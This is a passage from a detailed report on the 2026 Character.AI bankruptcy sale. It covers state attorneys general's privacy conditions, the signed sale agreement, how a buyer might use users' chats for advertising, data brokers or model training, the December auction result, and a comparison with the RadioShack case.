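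The blog's reassurance about the privacy policy has a similar weakness, because a worried user would probably take it to mean that their chats would not be transferred. The company itself held that the policy allowed a transfer, so only someone who already knew about the business-transfer clause would have understood the statement correctly.

### What the court would have to find

To win on the policy alone, the states would have to convince Judge Shannon that the version in force on 12 October prohibited the transfer, despite the business-transfer clause. Even then, they might not stop the sale. Because the company had accepted the ombudsman the states asked for, the judge could still approve a sale that conflicted with the policy unless someone showed that it would break other law.

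The states would therefore need to show a violation of some other law. To find deception, the judge would have to decide that reasonable users took the policy as a promise that covered a sale of the company, and that the promise mattered to them. An old version of the policy without the business-transfer clause would be the best evidence. To find a violation of the children's privacy law, he would have to decide that the archive for sale contained data from children under 13, that the law applied to the service, and that handing the data to a new owner counted as a disclosure. The buyer might dispute the last point by arguing that it was only taking the company's place.

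The company has an easier task. It could win by persuading the judge that the clause covers the sale of a whole platform, in which case the special rule for personal data would not apply. If he disagreed, it could still argue that the states had raised suspicions without proving a violation. It would also have to meet the ordinary requirements for a 363 sale, including adequate notice, which could be difficult to show because it had relied on blog posts.

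The company probably has the stronger case on the text of the policy, and a judge who looked only at the text might well approve the transfer of adults' chats. The states have a better case for minors' chats, and possibly for chats written before August 2025. Judge Shannon could accept part of the states' case by removing those chats from the sale.

His approval would not necessarily settle whether the company had deceived its users. A state could still bring that case in its own courts, but any penalty would come from a bankrupt company with many other creditors, and the buyer would already own the chats.

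## The conditions the states sought on any buyer

In October, 40 attorneys general listed what they would expect of any buyer of Character.AI. In November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the offer from Smirks and Pangs and to exclude some of the chats from any sale it did allow.

### The October list

The notice of 14 October set nine conditions, by Rijo's count. Bot Mutiny's summary also lists nine, though the notice may divide them differently. A buyer would have to do the following:

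1. Check users' ages by some method besides asking for a date of birth.
2. Restrict open-ended chats for under-18s.
3. Remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers.
4. Have safeguards for users in a crisis, such as those who talk about suicide.
5. Run a privacy programme, which normally means written rules for handling personal data and staff responsible for them.
6. Let users opt out of advertising uses of their data once, for every device they use.
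7. Use chats to train or fine-tune AI models only in ways that users, or their parents, have validly agreed to.
8. Take over the data only after all users have had a chance to delete theirs.
9. Stop making misleading claims about the app's safety and about whether its characters are human.

A local news report on the New York attorney general's statement, *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026), describes some of the demands more broadly, as clear disclosures about how the company uses data and limits on any commercial use of private conversations without valid consent. Those limits would cover advertising as well as training.

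The company already had some of the safeguards the states wanted: age checks, a ban on open-ended chats for minors, and a pop-up for users who mentioned suicide. But according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states considered the limits on minors incomplete and "not compulsory". For a buyer that planned to keep the current system, the conditions would mostly remove the option of dropping these safeguards later.

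Other conditions would change the product. A buyer that deleted every "therapist" character would have to keep checking for new ones, because users build many of the characters themselves. The states also wanted a user's choice to opt out of targeted advertising to be attached to their account. Websites often store an opt-out in the browser, so someone who opts out on a laptop still gets targeted advertisements on their phone.

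The word "validly" matters in the training condition because only a parent can validly agree for a young child. But the condition covers a buyer's future conduct, and the company had already trained models on users' chats.

### What the November objection asked for

The press releases did not make clear whether the states wanted the court to block the sale or change its terms. Oregon's attorney general told the court not to approve the sale, while Maryland's wanted different terms. The California Attorney General opposed a sale "with no safeguards for consumers", which could mean either.

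The states mainly asked the court to reject the deal with Smirks and Pangs. As a fallback, they asked for a sale that excluded children's chats and other sensitive data and, according to Bot Mutiny, included conditions to protect users.

Even the states' main request applied to this deal, not to every possible sale. In the objection, as quoted by Hong, the states argue that state law bars the company from selling users' personal information, and that the platform "cannot be transferred without the safeguards" required by consumer-protection and chatbot laws. This implies the states could accept a new owner for the app if those safeguards were in place. They were much less willing to let the chats be sold with it.

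In the objection, the states returned to two subjects from October, complaining that the buyer would not have to honour opt-outs or deletion requests. Their general demand for safeguards probably also covers several other October conditions, such as help for users in crisis, which chatbot laws in New York and California already require. Age checks and "therapist" characters are less prominent in accounts of the November requests, but the states had not withdrawn those conditions.

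The main additions were exclusions, which would keep certain chats out of the sale. In October the states had asked that users be allowed to delete their chats, but that would help only people who heard about the sale and acted in time. Someone who used the app for a month in 2023 would probably do neither. If the court excluded that person's chats, the person would not have to do anything to protect them.

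Exclusion is harder to carry out, however, because the company would have to decide which chats count as sensitive, and it is hard to tell role-play from genuine confession. Leaving out whole accounts, such as those unused for a year, would be simpler but would give the buyer a smaller archive.

The states also asked the judge to exclude from the sale AI models trained on the sensitive data, Jones reports. This request covers what the October condition on training left out. It is the most drastic of their requests, because a buyer needs a model to run the app but doesn't need the old chats.

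### The conditions and the signed agreement

Rijo found that the agreement signed on 16 November contained no privacy or safety commitments by the buyer after closing. It therefore did little to meet the conditions the states had sought in October.

The table counts a condition as met only if the agreement would oblige someone to fulfil it.

| October condition | In the signed agreement | What users had instead |
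|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Absent | The seller's statement about age checks, which lapses at closing |
| Limits on minors' chats | Absent | The company's voluntary ban, which a buyer could lift |
| No "therapists", "doctors" or "lawyers" | Absent | Pennsylvania's case, which is against the old company |
| Crisis safeguards | Absent | Chatbot laws in some states |
| Privacy programme | Absent | General privacy laws, where a state has one |
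| Opt-outs for the whole account | Absent | Records of existing opt-outs, which pass to the buyer |
| Limits on training | Absent | The seller's statement about consent, which lapses at closing |
| Chance to delete before a sale | Absent, though partly met in practice | The option to delete an account, for users who knew about the sale |
| No misleading claims | Absent | State consumer-protection laws |

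The agreement does not meet the states' November exclusions either, because the assets for sale include both the chats and the AI models, according to Rijo.

The law would require some of the nine missing conditions of any owner, so their absence is less serious than it looks. A buyer that lied about the app's safety, for example, could face a lawsuit whatever its contract said. The limits on minors' chats and on training are less secure, because in many states a new owner could argue that no law clearly required them. Users would then depend on the owner's goodwill.

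### How to make a condition binding

The October list set out for bidders what the states wanted, but it was not binding. A bidder could ignore it and risk a court challenge.

Character Technologies and the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, could have written the conditions into their contract, which both had kept the right to amend. But normally only the parties can enforce a contract, and after closing the seller would be winding up its affairs and would lose nothing if the buyer refused to delete a chat. To be of much use, a promise in the contract would have to last beyond closing and give the states or users a right to enforce it.

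A condition in the sale order would be stronger, because it could cover users in every state and the judge could fine a buyer that disobeyed.

Judge Shannon had already attached a condition to an approval when he made the company name the backer of Smirks and Pangs, despite the company's argument, reported by Hong, that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy and make it harder to compete in AI. But the company could meet that condition with one sentence, while the states wanted duties that would last for years. Smirks and Pangs had also made its purchase depend on an order that imposed only duties it had accepted.

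An order has to be precise to be useful. In 2019, in a case about another kind of bankruptcy order, the Supreme Court held that a court should not punish someone for contempt if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order barred their conduct. An order to delete a user's chats within 30 days of a request would leave little room for doubt, but a buyer ordered to "run a privacy programme" could easily dispute whether it had broken the order.

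The vaguer conditions would fit better in a settlement between the buyer and the states. Such an agreement can be many pages long and require regular reports, and each state can usually enforce it in its own courts. In the 23andMe bankruptcy, several states agreed not to oppose the sale in return for safeguards that included a permanent right to deletion, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

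A settlement protects only the residents of the states that sign it, unless the buyer agrees to more. Nine states, including Texas, had not joined the November objection. A buyer might well choose to apply the same rules nationwide to save trouble. The states would also have to settle quickly, since the buyer would have less reason to bargain once the judge had approved the sale.

The best option for users would probably be a settlement whose main terms the judge also wrote into the sale order. The states could then enforce those terms in either court, and the buyer could not use them as a reason to withdraw because it would have already accepted them.

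Any of these methods could fail if the chats changed hands again. According to Bot Mutiny, the states complained that Smirks and Pangs could hand the data to an affiliate or another buyer without having to notify anyone. A condition therefore needs to bind later owners and require notice before a transfer. The buyer is also a new company set up for this purchase, so the states might be able to collect a fine only from that company's assets. They could reduce this risk by asking Octave, the investment firm behind it, to guarantee the buyer's promises.

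### What the conditions might cost

If the conditions make the platform less profitable, bidders will offer less and creditors will recover less. Nobody has published an estimate of how much less, but rough estimates are possible for some of the conditions.

Excluding minors' accounts should be fairly cheap. They made up just under 10 per cent of the US accounts in the company's 2025 count, so their share of the $10 million price would have been about $1 million even if the whole price had been for US accounts. They are probably worth less than that, because minors can no longer hold open-ended chats, though some would have come back as paying adults. The company owed more than $50 million, so losing $1 million would cost its creditors at most two cents per dollar owed.

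Telling users that they could delete their chats should be cheaper still. Bulk email services generally charge less than a dollar per thousand messages, so emailing all 163 million past and present users should cost under $163,000, which is less than the company was losing in a day. Dealing with replies and dead addresses would add to this, and the company may not have an email address for everyone. Even so, the total seems unlikely to justify the company's claim that contacting users, even by email, was "cost-prohibitive".

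Advertising limits would cost the owner more. The app earned about $2.5 million from advertisements in August 2026. If a tenth of users opted out and advertisements shown to them earned half as much, the owner would lose about $125,000 a month, or $1.5 million a year. That is a large loss for a business priced at $10 million.

Excluding the trained models could be the most expensive condition. The app runs on open-source models, so a buyer could download the originals and adapt them again using only the chats it was allowed to use. But that would take time and skilled staff, most of whom had left for Disney, and users might not like how their characters talked afterwards. These problems might lead some bidders to drop out.

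Some conditions could leave the price unchanged or even raise it. A bidder that plans to obey the law has already allowed for its legal duties, so an order repeating them should cost it little. Bidders also dislike uncertainty. Rijo reports that the company's banker said lawsuits and regulators had scared off buyers before the bankruptcy. A bankruptcy sale is meant to free the buyer from the old lawsuits, but it would still have to deal with the regulators. A settlement specifying what 42 attorneys general expected might be worth more to the buyer than the freedom it gave up.

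The states could have made their conditions easier for bidders to price by publishing a draft sale order with the exact wording they would accept. A bidder can estimate the cost of a 30-day deletion deadline much more easily than the cost of "a privacy program".

### The replies

By 6 December, the company was not known to have answered either list point by point. Its general position was that its privacy policy allowed the transfer and would continue to protect users.

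The company made one important concession when it said it would not transfer the accounts of under-18s. This meets part of the states' November fallback request, but it would not cover minors whom the company had recorded as adults, adults' sensitive chats, or the trained models.

In their October list, the states asked only that users have a chance to delete their chats, not that every user agree before the chats moved. The company could argue that asking so many people for permission is impractical, which would be a fair objection to a consent requirement. 23andMe's lawyers said much the same about its 13 million customers, according to ABI.

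Smirks and Pangs and Octave had not publicly responded to the conditions either. The buyer could veto new duties under the contract, but it might not have refused them all.

The creditors had taken no known public position. Most would presumably prefer a higher price to stricter conditions, but the company was losing money every day the sale was delayed, so a long fight with the states could cost them more than accepting the cheaper conditions.

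## What a buyer could do with the chats

On 12 November 2026, two days before Character Technologies named a buyer for the platform, the Consumer Federation of America wrote to Judge Shannon about the chats. The federation represents nearly 250 consumer groups and had tested the app's "therapist" characters. Ben Winters, its director of AI and privacy, warned that the chats could be abused, "especially by data brokers, advertising tech companies, and surveillance contractors" (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*).

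Winters also wrote that the company's AI models already incorporate users' conversations, and that "there is precedent for demanding algorithmic disgorgement", meaning forcing a company to delete its models. The letter came with the federation's January 2026 report on Character.AI. A researcher had tested the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters, and all five said the conversation was confidential. When the report came out, Winters said that "constant privacy violations" should prompt regulators and legislators to act (Consumer Federation of America, 2026).

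The four-page letter was not a formal objection and did not ask the judge for any particular order. Winters used stronger language with Bloomberg Law, calling the situation "one of the, if not the biggest nightmare scenario". EPIC's *AI Weekly* reproduced the passage on 25 November.

An invented example shows how each use would work. Dana is 19 and lives with her parents and brother in a town of 20,000 people. In March 2026, on the family's wifi, she tells a character that she has started to harm herself. Character.AI stores the message with her profile, email address and the house's IP address. Constantin reports that the buyer would also get flagged users' risk scores, which would include Dana's if the company flagged her. Because Dana is an adult, the company's promise to leave minors' accounts out of the sale does not cover her.

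### Advertising

The easiest way to use Dana's chat for advertising is inside the app. Software could scan her messages and attach a label such as "anxiety" or "self-harm" to her account, and advertisers could pay to reach people with that label. The owner would not need to match her to other records, because she is already logged in. Character Technologies told the court that it did not share the content of chats for advertising, but a new owner might.

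To reach her outside the app, the owner would need to match her to an account elsewhere, and her email address is the best way to do that. The owner could upload a list of addresses to a social network, which would compare them with its members' addresses and show advertisements to the people it found. According to the FTC, the online therapy company BetterHelp did this in 2017 and 2018, uploading more than 7 million email addresses to Facebook, which matched more than 4 million of them to accounts. BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

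An IP address can also lead to Dana's household:

1. Her phone, her brother's laptop and the family television all use the same router, so websites and apps usually see one IP address for all of them.
2. Advertising firms keep databases called identity graphs, which link IP addresses to email addresses, postal addresses, devices, and details such as age and income.
3. The app's owner gives such a firm Dana's IP address and the label from her chat.
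4. The firm finds the address in its graph and adds the label to the household.
5. Advertisers pay to show advertisements on that household's devices.

An advertisement for a self-harm clinic could then appear on the television while her parents were watching. They would not see her chat, but they might start to wonder whether she was harming herself.

Matching by IP address often fails, though. Advertisers rely on these matches to connect billions of dollars of spending with real consumers, according to AdExchanger's *IP Address Match Rates Are a Joke*. The data-checking company Truthset tested nearly a billion IP records from six data providers against the records of two internet providers and a television distributor. The Coalition for Innovative Media Measurement (CIMM), which helped commission the study, reports that 16 per cent of the links from IP addresses to email addresses were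 correct, as were 13 per cent of the links to postal addresses.

The errors multiply because a campaign usually depends on several matches in a row. Truthset's chief executive, Scott McKinley, told Digiday that labelling a connected television takes three or four matches, each probably adding at least 50 per cent error. Truthset's *Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025) gives an example in which the links between email and postal addresses are 51 per cent accurate and the demographic details 43 per cent. Even with perfect IP matches, only about 21 per cent of the advertisements would reach the intended kind of person. If IP-to-postal matches were 13 per cent accurate and the errors were independent, the share would fall to about 3 per cent.

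So the clinic's advertisement would probably miss Dana's family. But the label might go to a neighbour's household instead, and nobody there would know why. Older chats are even more likely to lead to the wrong house, because internet providers reassign IP addresses and people move.

Deleting IP addresses from the archive would therefore do little to prevent targeted advertising if the buyer still received the email addresses.

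### Data brokers

A data broker collects information about people, often without dealing with them directly, and sells it to other firms. The new owner could sell a broker copies of the chats, or a list of users and the problems they had mentioned. The list would be easier to sell, since most of the broker's customers would have no use for months of role-play.

The broker would then merge the list with other records. If it already had Dana's email address from a shop, it might also have her postal address, her age and some of her purchases. It could add "self-harm, 2026" to her record and sell it to a clinic, a seller of supplements or a fraudster posing as a counsellor. Each customer would have its own copy, so Dana could not erase the copies by deleting her Character.AI account.

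Federal law restricts the sale of such records for decisions about jobs, credit or insurance, but there are fewer limits on marketing lists. Surveillance contractors, the third group in Winters's warning, could also buy the chats. US government agencies have bought phone location data from brokers without a warrant, and they could also be interested in chats.

There is already a market for this kind of information. For a 2023 report, Joanne Kim of Duke University contacted 37 data brokers, and 11 were willing to sell data about Americans' mental health. More recently, the security firm Koi found browser extensions with more than 8 million users that collected people's conversations with AI chatbots. The company behind them is affiliated with the data broker BiScience. Koi says the chats, including medical questions and "personal dilemmas", were sold for "marketing analytics purposes" (Infosecurity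 Magazine, *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations*). The buyer of Character.AI would receive four years of chats at once, linked to accounts, without having to collect them from people's browsers.

What the law would do for Dana depends on where she lives.

- **Oregon** banned the sale of data about under-16s and of precise location data in 2025. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Privacy & AI Top 10* (2025) counted it and Maryland as the only two states with protections like these at the time. Dana is too old for the first ban, and an IP address is usually too imprecise for the second.
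- **Maryland** also bans the sale of sensitive data, including health data, whatever the person's age. This would help Dana if her chat counted as health data, which seems likely.
- **Washington** requires a person's signed permission before a company sells their health data, and lets people sue over violations.
- **California** has a website where residents can tell all registered data brokers to delete their data with one request. Brokers had to start acting on these requests in August 2026.

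Some of these laws make an exception when a business changes hands in bankruptcy, but the exception would not normally cover a later sale by the new owner to a broker. The harder problem is detecting such a sale, since Dana would probably never learn that a broker had her record, and a regulator might not either.

### AI training

A chatbot company can learn more from chats than from most other text because they show how real people responded to what a chatbot said. According to TechSpot, long, emotionally candid dialogue helps developers make chatbots sound more human and keep users engaged. Character.AI also lets users ask for another version of a reply and choose the one they like. If the archive records those choices, a developer could train a model to give replies like the ones users chose.

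Other companies would probably pay for this kind of material. According to Smalley, Google has offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to use in training models. Character.AI's chats would take a developer less work to prepare than airline records, because they are already conversations between a user and a chatbot.

Kentucky has already accused Character.AI of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its model, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI*. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples.

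A language model trained on the chats can also reproduce private passages from them. The model predicts the next word in a text, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct word more likely. If a passage appears many times in the training text, the model may learn the exact sequence of words, and someone who types the beginning can then get the rest.

A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured this in 2025, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave models short extracts from books and calculated how likely each model was to reproduce the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for 42 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13 per cent. The gap is probably mainly because passages from *Harry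 Potter* appear all over the internet.

Dana's chat is more like *Sandman Slim*. It would appear once in the training data, and a stranger would have to guess how it began. The risk would be higher if the owner fine-tuned a model on the same chats several times, or if Dana had repeated a detail such as her address. The chance of a leak seems small for any one user, but with millions of users, the model might well reproduce some passages. Jones notes that European data protection authorities have warned that people can sometimes recover personal data from a model.

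Two other effects are more likely. A stranger could read the chat, because AI companies often pay contractors to review and label samples, and the model could get better at holding the attention of people in Dana's position. The same chats could also teach a model to recognise someone at risk and direct them to help. What the model learns depends on what the owner rewards in training, and an owner that earns money from time spent in the app has a reason to reward long conversations.

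### Why removing names does not make a chat anonymous

A buyer might offer to remove names, email addresses and IP addresses before using the chats. This would stop the matching described above, but it would leave the facts in the chats themselves.

Suppose Dana has mentioned her age, her town and her Saturday job at a vet's. A town of 20,000 people has roughly 130 women aged 19, and perhaps one or two of them work at a vet's. Those three facts are enough to find her, and someone who chats for months reveals many more. Software can easily remove a phone number, but has much more difficulty recognising that "the vet's by the old cinema" identifies a person. Removing every such detail would also make the chats much less useful.

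AI has made the search easier. Saubestre, the privacy analyst, told Smalley that AI makes sensitive traits easier to infer, and that many people don't realise how easily months of detailed chats can identify them.

In late 2025 the AI company Anthropic published transcripts of interviews that its chatbot had conducted with professionals, after removing identifying details. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, used widely available AI models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, which in some cases identified the scientist.

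Scientists are unusually easy to find, because their work is online under their names. Dana has published nothing about her self-harm, so the same method might fail on her. But a former boyfriend or a colleague at the vet's could recognise her from the chat without any software. A searcher could also identify the wrong person if the user had invented the job and the town in role-play.

### How likely these uses are

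As of 6 December, there was no public evidence that Smirks and Pangs, or its owner Octave, planned to sell the chats to brokers or use them to target advertisements. Winters wrote his letter before Character Technologies had named a buyer, so he was warning about buyers in general. The company says the buyer is acquiring the platform to keep running it.

That plan would give the buyer a reason to be careful, because the app could lose much of its revenue if users learned that it was selling their private chats. The BetterHelp case also suggests that the FTC would look into such sales.

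Privacy lawyers and analysts disagree about how much the law would restrain a buyer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center reports that Calli Schroeder, its senior counsel, described bankruptcy as a "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge" situation. Saubestre told Smalley that a buyer would still have to follow the old privacy policy, though it could change its practices if users consented, and it might offer them incentives to agree. Schroeder's description goes too far, since state privacy laws apply to the new owner like any other company. But Saubestre may be too confident about the old policy, because the contract does not commit the buyer to it.

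AI training seems the most likely of the three uses, because Character.AI already trains on chats and a new owner would only have to continue. Receiving the advertising accounts and the conversations together would make it easier for the buyer to base advertising on chats. Selling the chats to brokers would carry the most legal risk and do the most damage to the app's reputation.

This could change if the app kept losing money. An owner that had given up on the service would no longer need to worry about losing users, and the archive might be one of the few things it had left to sell.

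## The December 2026 auction and its result

Character Technologies held its auction on 1 December and announced the winning bidders the next day. Smirks and Pangs, the company formed in November to bid for the platform, won it with an offer of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration", according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. Disney won the technology licence at its opening price of $20 million. Character Technologies said that the accounts of under-18s would not go to the buyer.

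As of 6 December, neither sale was final. Judge Shannon still had to approve both, and the hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

### The bids

| Assets | Winner | Opening offer | Winning offer | Backup bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | Smirks and Pangs | $10 million in cash, plus assumed debts | $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration | Immersive Holdings LLC, at $22.5 million plus non-cash consideration |
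| Technology licence and certain legal claims | Disney | $20 million | $20 million | None announced |

The company gave only the total for the platform. The cash figure comes from The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) and from Faisal, who attributes it to the company. Faisal is the only source for the size of Immersive's bid, so that number is less certain. Faisal also says that Disney's licence covers the code for training models and keeping them safe, but not the finished models.

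If the cash figure is right, more than $7 million of the winning bid is not cash. The company has not explained what it is. Most of it is probably debt the buyer would take over, since the opening offer included some, such as overdue bills on contracts the buyer wanted to keep. The buyer's list of contracts has grown from 55 to 58, by The News International's count. A stalking horse can also often count its break-up fee towards its own bid, which would add $350,000.

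When a buyer takes over some of the debts, the other creditors benefit. If Smirks and Pangs pays a server company's overdue bill, that company no longer needs a share of the sale money. Shares in the buyer, or a promise to pay later, would be worth less to creditors who have already waited months for their money.

The $10 million opening offer should therefore be compared with $24.7 million, about two and a half times as much. The $24.7 million works out at $1.14 for each US account in the company's 2025 count, or between four and five months of revenue at August's rate. Because both stalking horses won, the estate owes neither of the break-up fees that the states had opposed.

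### Why the price rose

The price rose mainly because another bidder wanted the platform. A first bidder with no visible rival has little reason to open with its best offer. Once a rival appears, bidding usually continues until one of them gives up, so the final price mostly reflects what the loser was willing to pay. Immersive apparently stopped at $22.5 million, and Smirks and Pangs might have gone well above $24.7 million if necessary.

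Few people would have predicted competing bids, because the search before the bankruptcy had produced only one proposal, and it was unusable. The company's banker blamed litigation and regulation, and the auction supports that explanation. The app had hardly become more attractive since then, and most of the staff had left for Disney, but a buyer could now expect to get it without the old lawsuits.

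The bidders also knew about the states' objection, which the coalition had filed four days before bidding closed. If they bid this much expecting the judge to impose conditions, the conditions are affordable. But they may have expected him to impose none, in which case the price is a poor guide to what the platform would sell for with privacy rules attached.

The higher price may also change who would pay for such rules. Disney had paid the company $7.5 million by 13 October, according to Rijo, and at least $5.5 million of that counts towards its $20 million. The two sales would therefore bring in $37–39 million in new cash. If the company had its reported $59.4 million when it filed, and then lost money at August's rate until the end of December, it would end the year with roughly $75 million, including the new cash, before paying its lawyers and bankers.

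Character.AI reportedly owes more than $50 million. If the total is close to that, creditors could recover most of what they are owed, and shareholders would bear part of the loss from a slightly lower sale price. If the total is much higher, or if people with legal claims win large sums, creditors would still bear that loss.

### When the company agreed to leave out minors' accounts

The announcement said that "no accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data" would go to Smirks and Pangs. The company probably agreed to this after the states objected on 20 November, though the evidence is indirect.

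The states asked the court that day to keep children's chats out of any sale, which suggests that the contract did not already exclude them. Constantin, on 26 November, and Hong, on 30 November, both described the chats of 2.1 million minors as up for auction. According to Rijo, the contract of 16 November contained statements by the company about minors, but a seller can make such statements and still sell minors' accounts.

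In November the company filed a copy of the signed contract, marked to show every change from the company's own template. A similar copy of the final contract, if the court file contains one, would show whether the exclusion was new.

The announcement gives no reason for the exclusion and does not attribute it to anyone. 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026) presents the exclusion as a clear answer to the 42 attorneys general, and Faisal writes that it "follows" their objections, but neither cites a court filing.

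Others could also have asked for minors' accounts to be excluded. The privacy ombudsman had objected to the bidder in November, and her job includes suggesting less harmful ways to sell. Smirks and Pangs also had its own reasons to agree. Minors can no longer chat freely on the app, so their accounts earn little, and their data carries more legal risk than anyone else's. The most likely explanation is that the states made the exclusion worth offering, and the buyer agreed easily because the accounts were worth little to it.

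### Which accounts count as under 18

The company has not said how it will decide who is under 18. It has the birth dates that users entered and, for some users, the results of the age checks it introduced in late 2025. "Under-18 users" most naturally means people who are under 18 now. The table applies that reading to five invented users.

| User in December 2026 | What the company's records show | Does the account go to the buyer? |
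|---|---|---|
| Aged 15, gave her true age | Under 18 | No |
| Aged 15, typed an adult's birth date and slipped past the age checks | Adult | Yes |
| Aged 15, typed an adult's birth date, but an age check caught her | Conflicting ages | Only if the company relies on the typed date |
| Aged 19, gave her true age and wrote all her chats at 16 | Adult | Yes |
| Aged 25, but an age check mistook him for a minor | Conflicting ages | Possibly not, in which case he loses his chats |

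Minors held 2.1 million accounts in March 2025. If their ages were evenly spread from 13 to 17, the owners of about 36 per cent of those accounts, or roughly 750,000, will have turned 18 by the end of December 2026. The number would be higher if older teenagers were more likely to use the app.

The states wanted to protect everything people wrote as minors, whatever their age now. For users who gave their true age, the company could do this fairly easily by comparing their birth date with the date of each chat. Some adults would be annoyed to lose chats from when they were 17, but the company could let them ask to have those chats transferred.

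An exclusion based on declared ages misses minors who gave a false age. To find them, the company could also search the chats for messages such as "I'm 14" or "my mum took my phone before school". Software would mistake some adults for minors, because some adults play schoolchildren in role-plays.

Those mistakes hardly matter for abandoned accounts, because an adult who left in 2023 will probably never notice that the company wrongly held back their account. But wrongly handing over a child's account gives the child's chats to a stranger. It therefore makes sense to leave out any abandoned account that shows signs of belonging to a minor, and to ask active users to prove their age.

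"Associated data" is also vague. It surely includes a minor's chats, but it is unclear whether it includes characters that a minor built for others to talk to. Some popular characters may have been built by 15-year-olds. If the sale excludes them, adults will lose characters they talk to every day, but if it includes them, the buyer will get something a child wrote.

The exclusion probably doesn't cover AI models trained on minors' chats either. The states had asked the court to keep such models out of the sale, but nothing in the announcement suggests the company agreed.

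### What happens to the data left behind

Whatever the buyer does not take stays with Character Technologies, unless the company deletes it. The announcement does not mention deletion.

After the sale closed, the company would have no app and very few staff, and many of its server contracts would belong to the buyer. Someone would have to pay to store the minors' chats and protect them from hackers. If the files stayed on the same servers for a while, the buyer might have physical control of data it had agreed not to take.

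The company may have a good reason not to delete all the chats at once, because parties to a lawsuit generally have to keep relevant evidence and Kentucky's case is about children's conversations with the app. A sensible arrangement would be to let only the courts and the parties' lawyers see the chats, and to delete them when the cases end. Without a deadline for deletion, the chats would remain part of the bankruptcy estate, and the company could in principle ask the judge to let it sell them to someone else, though this seems unlikely with 42 attorneys general watching.

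Minors would presumably lose their accounts when the platform is sold, along with the old chats they can still read. Those who want a copy would need to export it before the sale closes, though the announcement contains no advice to do so.

The exclusion also does not stop minors from joining the app under its new owner. A 15-year-old whose account is not transferred on 31 December could open a new one on 1 January with a false birth date.

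### What remains of the states' concerns

About nine in ten of the US accounts in the 2025 count would still go to the buyer, and the exclusion does not protect adult users. Their chats, including those with "therapist" characters, would be transferred along with the profiles, IP addresses and risk scores that Bot Mutiny lists among the coalition's concerns.

The company gave these users only its general assurance that Smirks and Pangs would maintain its safety and privacy standards. Colin Adams, the chief executive, said much the same. Neither statement mentions reselling the chats or using them to train AI.

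The final contract might contain firmer promises than the November version, which had none about privacy after closing. But if the buyer had agreed to delete adults' chats on request, the company would have had good reason to announce that along with the exclusion of minors.

On 30 November, the day before the auction, North Carolina Attorney General Jeff Jackson asked the court to "block the sale of all of this data about children" while the states worked through the legal steps to protect it, according to Bot Mutiny. This is one of the last known statements by a member of the coalition. The exclusion meets much of his request, but it does not cover children whom the company recorded as adults. On 3 December, The News International reported that state regulators were still pushing back ahead of the hearing, but it quoted no attorney general on the auction's result.

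### What the judge can do

The states can raise fewer objections after the auction than before it, because the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* bars late objections to a stalking horse bidder unless they concern changes to the bidder's contract. If the exclusion of minors is such a change, the states can argue at the hearing that it defines minors too narrowly. They can also still rely on their November objection.

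Smalley notes that Judge Shannon can restrict or block the sale of user data. The easiest restriction would be to write the exclusion of minors' accounts into the sale order, with a definition of such accounts and a date for deleting their data. Smirks and Pangs has already agreed to go without these accounts, so it would have little reason to withdraw over this condition.

Conditions about adults' chats are riskier, because the November contract let the buyer refuse duties it had not accepted. But the judge is in a stronger position than he was in November, when no rival bidder was publicly known. If Smirks and Pangs withdrew, Immersive could buy the platform for about $2.2 million less in cash, a modest loss compared with having no buyer.

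But Immersive might refuse the same conditions, and users know even less about it. The announcement does not say who owns Immersive. The promise about minors names only Smirks and Pangs, so it is unclear whether Immersive would have to exclude minors' accounts from its purchase. An order excluding those accounts from a sale to any buyer would settle this.

The judge could also approve Disney's licence and postpone the platform sale. But the order that the company proposed in October treats the licence, the September agreements and the legal releases as a "single, interrelated, and integrated transaction". If he signed it unchanged, he would also approve the releases, which the states have opposed since October.

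Delaying the platform sale by a week would cost about $2 million at August's rate of loss. But the company does not expect to close either sale until about 31 December, so the judge could spend several days studying the privacy ombudsman's advice without necessarily delaying the closing.

Under the federal bankruptcy rules, a sale order normally takes effect 14 days after the judge signs it, though he can shorten or waive the wait. Unless he does, he would have to sign by 17 December for the sale to close on the 31st. The wait gives objectors time to appeal and to ask a court to put the sale on hold. This matters to the states because an appeal generally cannot undo a sale to a good-faith buyer once it has closed.

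## How the sale compares with RadioShack and 23andMe

State attorneys general won privacy conditions on the sale of customer data in two earlier bankruptcies. In 2015 the electronics chain RadioShack tried to sell its customer records, in a case that was also in Delaware, before Judge Shannon. In 2025 the genetic-testing company 23andMe sold its business along with millions of people's DNA results. Dozens of states objected in each case, and both sales went ahead with the conditions.

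### RadioShack, 2015

RadioShack filed for bankruptcy on 5 February 2015. Its databases held about 117 million customer records, with more than 170 categories of information, according to RadioShack's *Notice of Agreement Regarding Sale of Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2015).

RadioShack had made an unusually clear promise not to sell this data. Since at least 2004, its website had told customers that it would not sell or rent their personal information "to anyone at any time", and signs in its shops said, "We pride ourselves on not selling our private mailing list."

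RadioShack left customer data out of its first auction, in March 2015. Reuters' *Shoppers' personal info not part of RadioShack sale* (2015) reports that Elise Frejka, the privacy ombudsman, confirmed this to Judge Shannon after several states had raised concerns. But in April the company proposed to sell customer data with its brand. It offered about 67 million names and postal addresses, 8.3 million of them with an email address, along with phone numbers and 21 details about purchases.

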